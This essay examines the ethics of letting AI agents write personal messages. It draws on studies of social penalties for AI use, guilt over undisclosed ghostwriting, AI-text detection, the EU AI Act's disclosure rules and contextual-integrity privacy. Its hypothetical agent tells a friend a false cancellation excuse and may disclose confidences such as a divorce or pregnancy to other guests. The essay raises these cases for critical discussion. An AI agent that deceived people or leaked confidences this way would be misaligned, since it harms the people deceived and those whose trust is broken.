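An early study found that software can absorb blame even when it only suggests replies. In *AI as a moral crumple zone*, Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung (2020) had people hold conversations that went either well or badly, using an ordinary messaging app or one that offered ready-made replies. When a conversation went badly, people with the AI-assisted app held their human partner less responsible and put some of the responsibility on the AI. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had used the title's phrase for human operators who take the blame when an automated system fails, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash, but in this study the software took some of the blame for a person.

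Their participants knew that the app was suggesting replies. Leo doesn't know that an agent was involved, so for now he blames only Maya. If she tells him that an agent wrote the text, he may well be less angry with her, whatever instructions she gave it. He would be right to forgive her if she had told it never to make up excuses. But if she had told it to say she had cancelled, the fact that it wrote the text would not be enough reason to forgive her.

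## How people judge those who delegate

Once they learn that software acted for Maya, Leo, who was turned away, may think a little better of her, and Tom, who was invited, may think a little worse. Psychologists have studied reactions like Tom's in some detail, but there were already a few memorable public examples before that research.

An early case was the letter Vanderbilt sent in February 2023 about the Michigan State shooting. The letter urged students to look after one another and ended with a line crediting ChatGPT, and some students found it perverse that nobody had taken the trouble to write it. During the 2024 Summer Olympics, Google advertised its Gemini software with "Dear Sydney", in which a father asks Gemini to help his daughter write a fan letter to the hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone. Many viewers thought a child's letter should come from the child, and Google stopped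 showing the advertisement before the Games ended. Such episodes mostly show the views of people annoyed enough to complain, so researchers have to ask other people directly to learn what they think.

### Love letters and computer code

Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, asked 3,935 British participants in six studies what they thought of people who hand tasks to AI. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. Some tasks were practical, such as writing computer code or drawing up a daily schedule. Others were part of someone's relationship with another person, such as love letters, apologies and wedding vows, which the researchers call socio-relational tasks. Collins, in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, also mentions a marriage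 proposal and a city tour planned for a friend.

Participants often thought worse of people who used AI than of people who did the work themselves, especially for the socio-relational tasks. Someone who used AI for a personal message seemed lazier and less caring, authentic and trustworthy, even when the writing was good. Participants also thought less of the work itself. They were far less critical of people who used AI for a dinner recipe or a schedule.

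Dislike of laziness or of AI alone can't explain why participants objected less to outsourced code than to an outsourced love letter. Code can take longer to write, so participants who only disliked laziness should have objected to it at least as much. Those who only disliked AI should have objected to both about equally.

The studies in the preprint of the same title compared people who used AI as a tool with people who left the whole task to it. Doing part of the work did not remove the penalty. According to a University of Kent summary of the research, participants still thought worse of AI users who finished the task themselves, gave good reasons for using AI and were honest about it. So people might still criticize Maya even if she read and approved the agent's drafts.

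PsyPost's *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* describes a study of workplace messages in which only about 40% of participants considered supervisors sincere if they had relied heavily on AI, compared with over 80% if they had used it only a little. Many participants were disappointed or frustrated to learn that AI had written most of a message, especially a congratulatory one.

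### From less effort to less care

Claessens and colleagues argue that observers think worse of people who outsource a task because those people put less effort into it. Observers take the reduced effort as a sign that the result is less authentically the person's own and that the person cares less about the task. In their view, people value effort partly for its own sake, but in a personal task they also treat it as a sign of authenticity and care. People don't take a spreadsheet formula as a sign of its author's affection, so they lose no such sign when software writes it.

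An experiment in the United States supports the account and suggests how large the penalty can be. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, had 647 people read an email of about 230 words from someone called Alex. In one version Alex was a close friend thanking them, and in another a stranger applying to be their nanny. Some participants learned that Alex had written every word, and others that a chatbot had written the email and Alex had changed nothing. They then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, friendliness and intelligence.

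The two groups' average ratings differed by 1.69 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 95% of the people who believed Alex wrote the email would have rated Alex above the average rating from those who believed a chatbot wrote it. One participant in the second group called Alex "lazy and insincere". But Zhu and Molnar tested an extreme case, since many people who use a chatbot for a thank-you message would at least change a few words.

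*People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes a second experiment that Zhu and Molnar ran seven months later with 654 people. The messages included texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. This time participants also estimated how much time and mental effort the sender had put in, and how accurately the message reflected the sender's feelings. They gave lower estimates of all three when they knew AI had written the message. The estimates of mental effort and accuracy together accounted statistically for the entire penalty.

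This result is expected if people judge sincerity by effort and character by sincerity. But the same participants gave all the ratings in one sitting, and someone who disliked Alex may well have rated Alex lower on everything. A stronger test would vary effort separately from the use of AI, for example by describing a sender who spent an hour with a chatbot getting an apology right. If readers forgave that sender, effort would be a better explanation than the use of AI.

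In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) included unkind messages to test whether people hold the use of AI against a sender or only find a kind message less convincing. Using AI should make the sender of an unkind message look even worse if people hold it against them, but not if it only makes the message weaker evidence about the sender.

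Their participants imagined planning a neighbourhood event with a friend called John. Depending on how the event went and who had organised it, John then sent them a message of thanks, an apology, a boast or a complaint that they were to blame. For half the participants, the message carried a label saying that AI had helped to write parts of it. In the larger of two studies, 280 people rated John's warmth, an average of items such as kindness and trustworthiness, on a scale from 1 to 7:

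| John's message | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label lowered John's rating by about a point when he was being kind, but did not lower it when he was unkind. The small rises in the last two rows could easily be due to chance, so the results do not establish that AI makes an unkind message seem kinder. They are evidence against the idea that people think less of a sender for using AI whatever the message says.

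In the smaller study, 119 people rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write as John did. Khadpe and colleagues divided the rating for a warm person by the sum of the two, so a score of 0.5 means that raters saw the message as no evidence of either warmth or coldness. John's apology scored 0.75 without the label disclosing AI help and 0.50 with it.

They also asked why John had used AI. About half of the explanations were that he needed help finding the right words. Others were that the subject was sensitive or that he lacked time, and only 9 of 145 were that he had little regard for the recipient. This is in some tension with the last step that Claessens and colleagues describe, in which people infer that an AI user cares less. The findings could both hold if readers become less sure that John cares without concluding that he doesn't, since that apology might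 come from a caring man who struggles with words or from one who doesn't care.

Tom could react to Maya's invitation in the same way. He has less reason than he thought to believe that she was looking forward to seeing him, though he need not conclude that she dislikes him or is lazy. Khadpe and colleagues cite earlier work in which people thought the senders of invitations and condolences less warm when the messages appeared to be AI-assisted, so even a delegated dinner invitation may make the sender seem somewhat less warm.

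### Help from software and help from people

Maya might wonder whether Tom would mind just as much if her sister had written the invitation. Wei, Kang and Liu, in *What if I Use Help for This?*, published in 2023, compared help from AI with help from people. They asked 114 Americans to imagine that a close friend had got help with something friends do for each other. Each person considered three of 25 activities and rated how much it would bother them, and how inappropriate it would be, if the help came from an online community such as Reddit or from an AI system. Higher numbers on the seven-point scale mean stronger objections:

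| What the friend does for you | Help from people online | Help from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a news story | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| Proposes things to do together | 2.64 | 3.04 |
| Writes a gratitude letter | 3.37 | 3.90 |
| Writes supportive messages when you need them | 4.53 | 5.34 |
| Writes a birthday card | 5.09 | 5.14 |
| Recommends a romantic partner | 5.82 | 5.55 |

The ratings for the two kinds of help were similar, averaging 3.78 for help from people and 4.02 for help from AI across all the activities. Someone who objected to one kind usually objected to the other. Only 10 to 16 people rated each activity, so the difference between the two ratings for any one activity means little. The differences between activities matter more. People objected more strongly when they thought that sincere effort was important or that the activity depended on personal judgement and feeling, and these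 two qualities predicted objections to human help about as well as objections to AI help.

Maya can take some comfort from the second row, since proposing things to do together is the activity most like inviting a friend to dinner. The same people might object more if they knew the agent had also chosen which friends to ask.

But Maya's sister, unlike strangers on Reddit, knows Tom and might reasonably take an interest in how Maya treats him. The results suggest that people dislike help from a stranger about as much as help from software, but they leave open whether people would welcome help from someone closer.

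The same group made a broader comparison in *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance* (2023). They asked 208 people to imagine that a close friend had offered them support, given them advice or celebrated their birthday, either alone, with AI or with another person's help. Participants thought a friend who used AI had made less effort than one who acted alone, and they were less satisfied with the friendship and less certain of the friend's involvement in it. The results for human help did not differ significantly from those for AI help, but with only about 70 people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

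At work, people do seem to treat help from AI differently from help from a person. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) reports on research in which people doubted the competence, effort and motivation of employees who used AI, and judged them more harshly than employees who had help from a colleague. Asking a colleague for help is a normal part of most jobs and may even show initiative, but asking someone else to comfort a friend is unusual.

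In friendship, much of the penalty probably comes from getting outside help with something personal, though using AI may add to it. This fits Battisti's view that Jamie's replies pose the same problem whether a friend or ChatGPT dictates them, and Weirich's guess that Vanderbilt's students would have been just as disappointed if the university had used a freelancer. Replacing Maya's agent with a human assistant might therefore do little to improve Tom's opinion of her.

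### What happens in a real conversation

Most of these participants judged imaginary people. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) instead studied real pairs of people who exchanged messages, some with the help of suggested responses called smart replies. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because smart replies offer much less than an agent that writes whole messages, but it could measure effects on real exchanges, which studies of imaginary people cannot. People who used the suggestions wrote in more positive language, and their partners felt closer to them and found them more cooperative. But the more people suspected their partner of using smart replies, the less cooperative and friendly, and the more domineering, they found that partner.

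Using the software improved a person's standing with their partner, but appearing to use it lowered their standing. The evidence for the second finding is weaker. Hohenstein and colleagues could randomly assign smart replies, but participants formed their own suspicions, and some may have suspected software because they already found their partner cold.

Later research supports the idea that AI can help people write more warmly. *Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised trial in which people replied to others who wanted emotional support. Those who received AI suggestions as they wrote expressed more empathy than those who did not, and people who had struggled to respond empathetically improved most. There was no sign of over-reliance on the tool. The recipients presumably got kinder replies, regardless of what they would have thought of the help.

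More recent work by Zhu and Molnar also suggests that people suspect AI use less often than one might expect. A third group read Alex's email without any mention of AI, and rated Alex as highly as those who knew that Alex had written every word. A fourth group, told that either Alex or a chatbot might have written the email, rated Alex only slightly lower.

From the size of that fall, Zhu and Molnar estimated how likely the fourth group thought it was that a chatbot had written the email. They assumed that an uncertain reader's opinion is an average of the two opinions she would have if she knew, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. On their standardised scale, the average rating was 0.39 when readers knew that Alex wrote the email, −0.94 when they knew a chatbot did, and 0.13 when they were uncertain. The implied probability is therefore

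(0.39 − 0.13) ÷ (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.2

or about one chance in five.

An estimate of one chance in five does not look naive for a single email. Zhu and Molnar consider it too trusting because 46% of their participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks, but the average participant had done so on only 2.25 of those 14 days, or about 16%. People may, however, save AI for long and careful messages like this one. The readers who had heard nothing about AI are better evidence of excessive trust, since they seem not to have allowed for its use at all.

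In these experiments, AI drafted or suggested words for a message that a person then sent. Participants did not judge a friend whose agent had picked the guests, written to them and answered their questions while she was at work. If people object to delegation because it leaves them less sure that a friend was thinking of them, they would probably object more to an agent that acts alone. But this is a prediction from experiments on drafting, and people might judge an agent differently, for example by treating it as a kind of booking system.

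### Whether a worse opinion means a worse act

Commenting on the research by Claessens and colleagues, Everett advises that "AI is no substitute for investing effort into our interpersonal relationships" (quoted in Collins). He may be right, but the studies measured how people judge those who use AI, and people can think worse of someone who has done nothing wrong. Three doubts concern how well the measurements apply to real friendships, and a fourth would remain even if they applied perfectly.

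Alex and John are fictional, and participants knew almost nothing else about them, whereas Tom has known Maya for years. If an agent's involvement makes an invitation weaker evidence that she likes him, it should matter less to someone with plenty of other evidence. But people also have more to lose in a real relationship. Collins mentions a newlywed who wrote on Reddit that she was deeply hurt to discover her partner had used ChatGPT for his wedding vows, even though she presumably had other reasons to believe he loved her. Real reactions may therefore be weaker than those in the experiments in some cases and stronger in others.

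The participants also came from few places. Claessens and colleagues studied people in Britain, and Zhu and Molnar studied people in the United States. *A Costly Co-Pilot?* extends the evidence to four studies in three countries, with 1,219 participants. They likewise judged people who used AI for a task to be less moral, less attractive as partners in cooperation and less deserving of the outcome. These countries are still a small part of the world, and customs about who may speak for whom vary widely, as the laws on proxy marriage show.

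People may also object to AI because they are not used to it. Etiquette books once advised against typing personal letters, but few people would now take offence at a typed one. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) reports on two studies of British and American adults in which people more familiar with AI found its use in communication more acceptable. The researchers collected the data in 2021 and 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. People who find such tools acceptable may also be more likely to try them.

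Later findings differ on how much familiarity with AI softens these judgments. In the research on employees, frequent AI users judged others less harshly for using it, but Molnar, writing for the University of Michigan, says participants' own use of AI made little or no difference to how they judged senders. The penalty had not disappeared by 2026. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, asked 547 people to read a work email or social media post in favour of remote work. Participants found the message less trustworthy and less authentic when they knew AI had been involved, even though it expressed no affection.

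Some objections may be hard to change. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial. They may be wrong about this, since people are not always good at predicting their own future opinions.

The fourth, more basic doubt is that even if everyone thought worse of people who delegate, they might be wrong about a particular sender. As Battisti pointed out, a person who is anxious about wording may use AI because she cares, and readers who infer that she cares less are mistaken about her. Their judgment gives her a practical reason to write the message herself, since she wants them to think well of her, but it doesn't show that she did anything wrong by getting help. Ratings of warmth also don't establish who should be responsible for the agent's mistakes.

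There may be good reasons to value effort that do not depend on what observers think. *The Machine Speaks* (2024) makes such a case by examining how letting machines speak for people affects their self-knowledge and relationships, while remaining neutral on whether people can have worthwhile conversations with machines. Someone who has to find words for a grieving friend may discover what she thinks about the person who died. She loses that chance if software finds the words, even if the friend never knows.

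Opinion matters more directly to what an act expresses. In Britain, a guest who wears a white dress to a wedding will seem to many people to be competing with the bride. She cannot make the dress a compliment just by intending it as one, and if she knows how others will take it and wears it anyway, she shows that she does not much mind. Delegated messages could work the same way. If Maya knows that Tom would see an agent's condolences as a sign that she couldn't be bothered, and has the agent write to him anyway, she shows some indifference to his feelings even if she is sorry about his loss. On this view, the studies help to establish what a delegated message means to the people who receive it, and do not merely record prejudice.

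This reply depends on Tom's reaction being reasonable, so he has to be roughly right about what Maya did and what it shows. If he thinks she just tapped a button, when she chose the guests herself and rewrote his invitation twice, he has misunderstood her, and she can correct him. If he takes offence because a dyslexic friend used software to put her sentences in order, he should probably reconsider. A friend's disappointment is a reason to look at what the sender did, but it doesn't by itself prove that she did too little.

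Reasonable reactions also depend on what friends are used to. If everyone in their circle let agents handle arrangements, Tom would have little reason to feel slighted when Maya chose the guests and her agent wrote the invitation. He could still reasonably mind if the agent wrote to him about his father's death, because he couldn't infer from the custom that Maya had thought about it.

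## Whether telling the other person is enough

Maya could tell Tom that an agent wrote to him. Many people feel that this would be enough, because they object to the sender hiding the delegation. Whether they are right depends on what she was hiding.

### Words, attention and presence

Tom may wrongly think Maya wrote his invitation and give her credit for a joke in it that makes him laugh. If she lets him, she commits a mild form of plagiarism, but this seldom matters much between friends unless the words were the whole point, as in a love poem.

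Tom may also be wrong about how much attention Maya gave the message. The agent's text opens with a question about his new flat, so he concludes that she has been thinking about his move. This mistake can do more harm than being wrong about who wrote the message, because people use signs of attention to judge how much a friend cares about them and how much to give in return. A recipient can also make it when he knows who wrote the words, as with the affectionate texts that Danaher imagined scheduling. If Maya spends twenty minutes choosing between the agent's drafts, Tom may correctly believe that she gave the message her attention while wrongly believing that she wrote it.

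Finally, a recipient may wrongly believe she is talking to a person. Believing the agent is Maya, Priya confides that she is nervous about Saturday because her last partner never got on with this group. The agent replies kindly, and Maya may never read the exchange. Hiding who wrote a message, or Maya's lack of attention to it, gives Priya false beliefs about Maya. Hiding Maya's absence also leads Priya to confide in software, which she would not have done knowingly. This seems the most serious of these deceptions, and it becomes much easier once an agent can reply by itself.

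Maya can mislead people without saying anything false, but her silence does so only if they assume something untrue and have good reason to assume it. People don't assume that whoever signs a birthday card wrote the verse, or that a dentist typed the appointment reminder. A text in a thread that two friends have used for years is different, because until recently only the friend could have written it. If Tom assumes that Maya spent an hour on "Sat 7, mine, bring nothing", the mistake is his own. If her agent asks about his flat in her style and he believes she wrote the question, she has helped cause his mistake and has more reason to correct it. If he asks her whether she wrote the text, she can no longer stay silent, and answering "of course" would be a lie.

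Custom could make such assumptions unreasonable, but it doesn't seem to have done so yet. Zhu and Molnar's readers didn't suspect AI use unless someone mentioned AI, and according to Molnar's article for the University of Michigan, this was equally true of readers who used AI at least every other day. The assumption that nobody else delegates their messages is a little odd in people who delegate their own, but Maya can still predict what Tom will assume, so she can't excuse her silence by saying that he should have known better.

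### Why senders feel guilty

Senders seem to know that not mentioning AI can mislead. Givi, Kirk and Hass (2026), in *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine’s Day could be disastrous*, describe five experiments in which hundreds of people imagined using AI to write messages to loved ones, such as appreciation emails, birthday cards and love letters. In every scenario, participants felt guiltier than when they imagined writing the message themselves. The researchers attribute the guilt to a "source-credit discrepancy", a gap between who wrote a message and who appears to have written it.

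Their comparisons help rule out other explanations. People felt no guilt about buying a card with a printed message, although that takes little effort, so laziness alone does not explain the guilt. They felt as guilty about having a friend secretly write the message as about using AI, so a dislike of machines does not explain it either. They felt less guilty if the message never reached anyone, which is consistent with guilt about misleading the recipient. But they may also have felt less guilty because nobody had received less attention than they deserved.

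Participants in the experiments also felt less guilty about messages to acquaintances than about messages to close friends. Both messages misstate their author to the same degree, so people must mind something besides false credit. Danielle Hass, one of the researchers, says in TechRadar's *I write about AI for a living* that the guilt comes when the recipient expects real personal investment. An acquaintance expects less, so staying silent about who wrote the message misleads him less.

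If dishonesty causes the guilt, owning up should relieve it. Hass told TechRadar that it probably would, but that a recipient who felt let down could make the sender feel guilty again, this time for hurting someone. She was predicting how real conversations would go, but her participants only imagined sending messages and may have reported the guilt they thought they ought to feel. She also told ABC News that people who had used AI before felt just as guilty as those who had not.

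### Signing the postcard

A person can believe that a text isn't really hers and still sign it. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, using GPT-3, a now very old language model, in 2022. They asked 30 people to each produce four postcards to a friend, as if from New York, and post them on a website. Participants wrote one postcard themselves, edited an AI draft of another, picked a third from three AI versions, and used the fourth exactly as the AI wrote it. They then filled in a blank box for the author's name.

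Participants mostly judged that the AI-written postcards belonged to the AI. Yet for each of those three postcards, 23 or 24 of the 30 participants did not name the AI in the author box. Training the model on a participant's own writing made no detectable difference to how often they named it.

In a second study, 96 people chose the author from a list that included the AI, and 71 of them named it. Among people who could not change their postcards, the share who credited the AI rose from 23% in the first study to 74% in the second. The studies differed in other ways too, but the list probably explains much of the rise. This suggests that many people in the first study were not trying to deceive anyone and had filled in the "author" box in the usual way. Users of a messaging app might disclose AI help considerably more often if the app offered "written with AI" as an option.

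People who did not want to label AI texts gave different reasons. One compared the AI to Word or Google Docs, which nobody credits, and seems to have thought there was nothing to reveal. Another feared that readers would take offence at someone who "couldn't be bothered", which is a reason to hide the AI's role precisely because readers would want to know about it. Draxler and colleagues suspect that people would credit AI even less often on a postcard they really sent, since they would have more at stake.

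### How easily the recipient could find out

Most people cannot recognise AI-written text by reading it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, summarises earlier research in which 4,600 people tried to identify AI-written self-descriptions and were right 50% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. People who write with language models every day do much better, at least with non-fiction, but Molnar's results suggest that they may not think to check whether a text is AI-written.

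Software is now very good at detecting AI-written text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave leading AI models a single document and a simple prompt asking who wrote it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the texts written entirely by AI, and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 written by people. At the study's prices, checking a document with one of the other leading models costs less than three cents.

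These were essays, news articles, stories and reviews, averaging 751 words. Tom could probably learn something by pasting a long letter from Maya into a chatbot, but a twelve-word invitation contains much less text for a detector to analyze.

The models also judged who had supplied the ideas, meaning who decided what to say. When a person had the ideas and AI wrote or polished the prose, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified the AI prose 81% of the time and attributed the ideas to a person 99% of the time. That distinction would help the dyslexic friend who dictates her thoughts and has software arrange them. When people retold an AI's stories in their own words, Fable 5.2 still attributed 98% of the ideas to AI, though other leading models did so much less reliably. So retyping the agent's condolences may not hide where they came from. This is still only a partial measure of attention,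 because a detector might establish that Maya decided what to say but not whether she thought about it for a second or an hour.

Tom is perhaps more likely to find out in conversation. He thanks Maya on Saturday for what she said about his new job, and she has no idea what he means.

### The sender's dilemma

If Maya tells Tom about the agent, she will probably lose some of his good opinion, since people are judged less favorably for using AI even when they are honest about it. If she hides it and he finds out, she will probably lose more. The evidence for the second claim is more anecdotal, but the newlywed who discovered the source of her husband's vows would probably have been hurt less if he had told her beforehand.

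Suppose that telling Tom costs Maya an amount *D* of his good opinion, and that being found out costs her *D* plus an extra amount *B* for having hidden it. If *p* is the chance that he finds out, hiding costs her *p*(*D* + *B*) on average. Hiding is therefore the better bet for her reputation whenever

*p* < *D* ÷ (*D* + *B*)

If being found out is twice as bad for the sender as admitting the delegation, she does better to hide it unless the chance of discovery is above one half. For a single short text, the chance is surely far lower. Zhu and Molnar therefore describe concealment as the rational strategy for senders who know about the penalty.

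Concealment is a worse strategy for someone whose agent writes often. If each message carries an independent 2% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one of fifty messages exposes her is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. One discovery would also make Tom wonder about the other forty-nine, and he could check them with a detector that did not exist when she sent them.

The calculation also leaves out what Maya owes Tom. If she keeps quiet because he would mind, his minding is a reason to tell him. If she says only that she used AI, he has to guess how much thought she gave the message. It would be more useful to say "I got help with the wording, but I've been worrying about your dad all week," provided it is true, because that tells him what he most wants to know. He may still think a little less of her, but he will be judging her on what she did.

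### A test of discomfort

Sarah Newman of Harvard's metaLAB, who worked with Tai on the confession box, told ABC News that someone thinking of using AI for wedding vows should imagine telling their partner. If they would be uncomfortable doing so, she said, they shouldn't use it.

The rule works well for Jamie, whose discomfort at telling Kia about the apologies would suggest that Kia was relying on a false belief. It would also identify the problem if Maya let the agent answer Priya's confidences. Because the sender applies the rule before sending anything, it can prevent a deception that an apology would only partly repair.

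But the rule gives the wrong answer for a dyslexic woman who has told none of her friends about her dyslexia. She dictates a letter to a friend whose mother has died and uses software to put her sentences in order. She would be very uncomfortable telling him about the software because she would have to explain why she needed it, so the rule implies that she shouldn't use it. Yet the thoughts are hers, she has spent an evening on them, and her friend is not mistaken about anything he has a right to know. Her discomfort comes from shame about her spelling, which is not evidence that she is wronging him.

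The rule fails in the other direction when the sender feels no discomfort. A man might have an agent write to his lonely father every Sunday and cheerfully tell anyone, including his father, that it saves him an hour. He passes easily, though his father may have reason to feel neglected. Newman offered the rule only as a guide, and it is more reliable if the sender asks what the discomfort is about. She should probably write the message herself if she fears that the recipient would learn how little she thought about him, but if she fears that he would learn something private about her, she may keep it to herself.

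### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has required some disclosure since 2 August 2026. Under Article 50, companies that provide AI systems must design them so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this rule to agents that manage correspondence, which must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. An email could carry a label at the top, but a vague mention of an "assistant" is not enough. The system must also disclose what it is when someone asks.

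The requirement to name the principal closely resembles Ludwig's condition that an audience must know it is dealing with a proxy. An agent would appear to break the rule if it answered Priya by itself, writing as "I" from Maya's number with no sign that it was software.

But the company would be at fault, not Maya. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities from its obligations on users. Article 50 doesn't require her to tell her friends about her agent, although other laws still apply to her. The company must still build disclosure into the product, even if all its customers are private individuals.

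The rule largely does not cover drafting. According to the European Commission, a recipient is not interacting directly with AI if a person has properly reviewed the text and sent it as the main party to the conversation. The possibility that someone could step in is not enough. So the software does not have to announce itself to Tom if Maya reads each invitation and sends it, but it does if she lets the agent send messages on its own. It is unclear whether quickly tapping "approve" on eight invitations counts as proper review. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

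Article 50 also requires companies to mark AI-generated text in a way that software can recognise, with an exception for standard editing. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, a law firm's briefing, reports that generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Another firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), puts the maximum fine for noncompliance at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Tom would not see such a mark without a tool to detect it. The Act's duty to label text visibly covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, so it does not apply to a birthday invitation.

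The law therefore mainly helps prevent people from mistaking software for a person, and does almost nothing about inattention. If Maya properly reviews a condolence written by her agent before sending it, the law does not require the software to be identified, and Tom may still believe that she spent an evening writing it.

### What telling leaves undone

Suppose the agent begins each conversation by saying that it is Maya's AI agent and is organising her birthday dinner. Tom no longer credits Maya with the agent's jokes, and Priya can save her worries for Maya. The agent has to say this at the start, because telling Priya on Sunday would not undo what she confided on Thursday.

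Openness also changes what the friends owe each other. If Tom knows that software has offered him a lift, he has reason to check with Maya before turning down another one. The rabbis let a principal invoke her agent's limits only against people who knew about the agent, which makes sense here. Maya still has to put things right if Tom relies on the offer, but he shares responsibility for checking. A line of small print that he had no real chance to notice should not give her the same protection.

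Telling the other person that an agent did the task does not supply any attention that was missing. Battisti argued about Jamie's case that Kia might have been unhappy even if she had known about ChatGPT all along. A widow who is told that an agent composed her friend's letter of condolence isn't deceived, but she still hasn't had a letter from her friend. The disclosure may even hurt her, but the remedy would be for her friend to write two plain lines, not to hide the agent's role.

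Telling the recipient that a message comes from software also doesn't excuse what the message says. If the agent had introduced itself to Leo as software before telling him that Maya had cancelled, the claim would still have been false. If it tells Priya about Tom's divorce, the person with a complaint is Tom, who isn't in the conversation, and it makes little difference to him whether she knows that software told her.

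## What an agent does to privacy between friends

If Maya's agent mentions Tom's divorce to Priya, Tom can complain that this invades his privacy. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains his complaint better than theories that define privacy as secrecy or control, because on her account it matters where the news goes next and on what terms. The divorce was no longer secret, since Tom had messaged Maya about it himself and his parents and solicitor presumably knew too. By telling Maya, he also seems to have given her some control over the information.

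### The five parts of an information flow

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, tried to explain why people object to street cameras and to loyalty cards that track what they buy. This was hard to explain with older theories, because these practices mostly collect facts that any passer-by or fellow shopper could see. She argued that every setting has its own norms about which facts are appropriate to reveal and how far they may spread. For example, a patient tells her doctor about embarrassing symptoms, and the doctor does not tell the patient's employer.

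In *Privacy in Context* (2010), Helen Nissenbaum described five parameters of a flow of personal information. The first three are the subject (the person the information is about), the sender and the recipient. The fourth is the type of information, such as a diagnosis, a salary or family news. The fifth is the transmission principle, which is the condition on which the information passes from sender to recipient. People may share something in confidence, for money, because the law compels them, because the recipient needs to know it, or because they expect a confidence in return.

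A practice can disturb a setting by changing any one of these. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) argues that a street camera removes reciprocity, since people can no longer see who is watching them. This is her reply to the common defence that anyone in the street could see the same things. The article also uses her theory to explain the anger people feel when a good friend tells others details of their troubled marriage. Tom's complaint is almost exactly the same. The subject and the type of information are the same as when he told Maya, but the recipient is new and he never agreed to the news going further.

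*Privacy in Context* calls such a change a prima facie violation, meaning it counts as a violation unless someone can justify it. To judge whether anyone can, Nissenbaum considers who gains and who loses, then wider values such as freedom and fairness, and finally the purposes of the setting itself. The last step is the distinctive part of her theory. Medical confidentiality protects patients from embarrassment, but it also serves medicine, because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away. The same purposes can justify breaking confidentiality, as when a doctor has to report an infectious disease to health officials.

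Friendship has no official purposes, but some are easy to name, such as trust. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), a critique of the theory, Diamantis quotes a passage from Nissenbaum's book that lists trust among the values that information norms support between friends and relatives. People can hardly confide in each other if they expect what they say to spread.

### Priya's pregnancy and Tom's separation

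Maya's messages contain two relevant pieces of news. Priya told her that she is pregnant and asked her not to tell anyone yet. Some time before his divorce began, Tom told her that he had separated from his wife. He did not ask for a promise, but he was confiding in a friend and expected to tell the others himself. In both cases the sender is also the subject, Maya is the recipient, and the news passed in confidence.

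If Maya writes the invitations herself, she doesn't pass this information to anyone. She can still use it, by leaving Tom's wife off the guest list or buying something Priya can drink. Nissenbaum now thinks her theory may need a sixth parameter for how people use information, but Priya and Tom would probably be glad of these uses. Maya only has to be careful that they don't reveal the information to the other guests, as a bottle of alcohol-free wine beside Priya's plate could.

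Suppose instead that Maya asks Hannah, who knows all the guests, to help her with the invitations, and lends Hannah her phone. Or suppose that she uses an agent that reads her messages, keeps a memory and runs on a company's servers. The table separates what the agent does into steps, because each changes something different:

| How Maya arranges the dinner | What happens to the news | What changes |
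|---|---|---|
| She writes the invitations herself | It stays with her | Nothing |
| Hannah helps, using Maya's phone | A mutual friend may learn it | Sender (now Maya), recipient (Hannah) and transmission principle (Maya breaks a confidence) |
| An agent reads her messages | Software processes whole conversations to find a few facts | Type of information, which now includes whatever the software can infer |
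| The agent keeps a memory | A remark to a friend becomes a stored note | Transmission principle, since the note is available for any later task |
| The agent runs on a company's servers | The company holds a copy | Sender (Maya), recipient (the company) and transmission principle (the company's terms) |
| The agent mentions it to another guest | A friend learns it | Recipient and transmission principle, as with Hannah |

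The subjects are the same in every row. Priya and Tom bear the risk of each new information flow, although neither asked for help with a dinner. Tom's wife, who never told Maya anything, is also a subject.

An agent that ran entirely on Maya's own computer and kept nothing afterwards would involve no company and leave no notes. It would be much like the search box in her messaging app, and Priya probably could not complain about that.

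The purposes of friendship justify only some of these flows. To arrange a dinner that brings friends together, the agent needs names, free evenings and a list of what people can't eat. It doesn't need to know why Priya is avoiding soft cheese, so Maya can tell it to leave out soft cheese without sharing the conversation in which Priya explained. The dinner may therefore justify a few narrow flows, but not opening years of messages to save Maya from writing a list.

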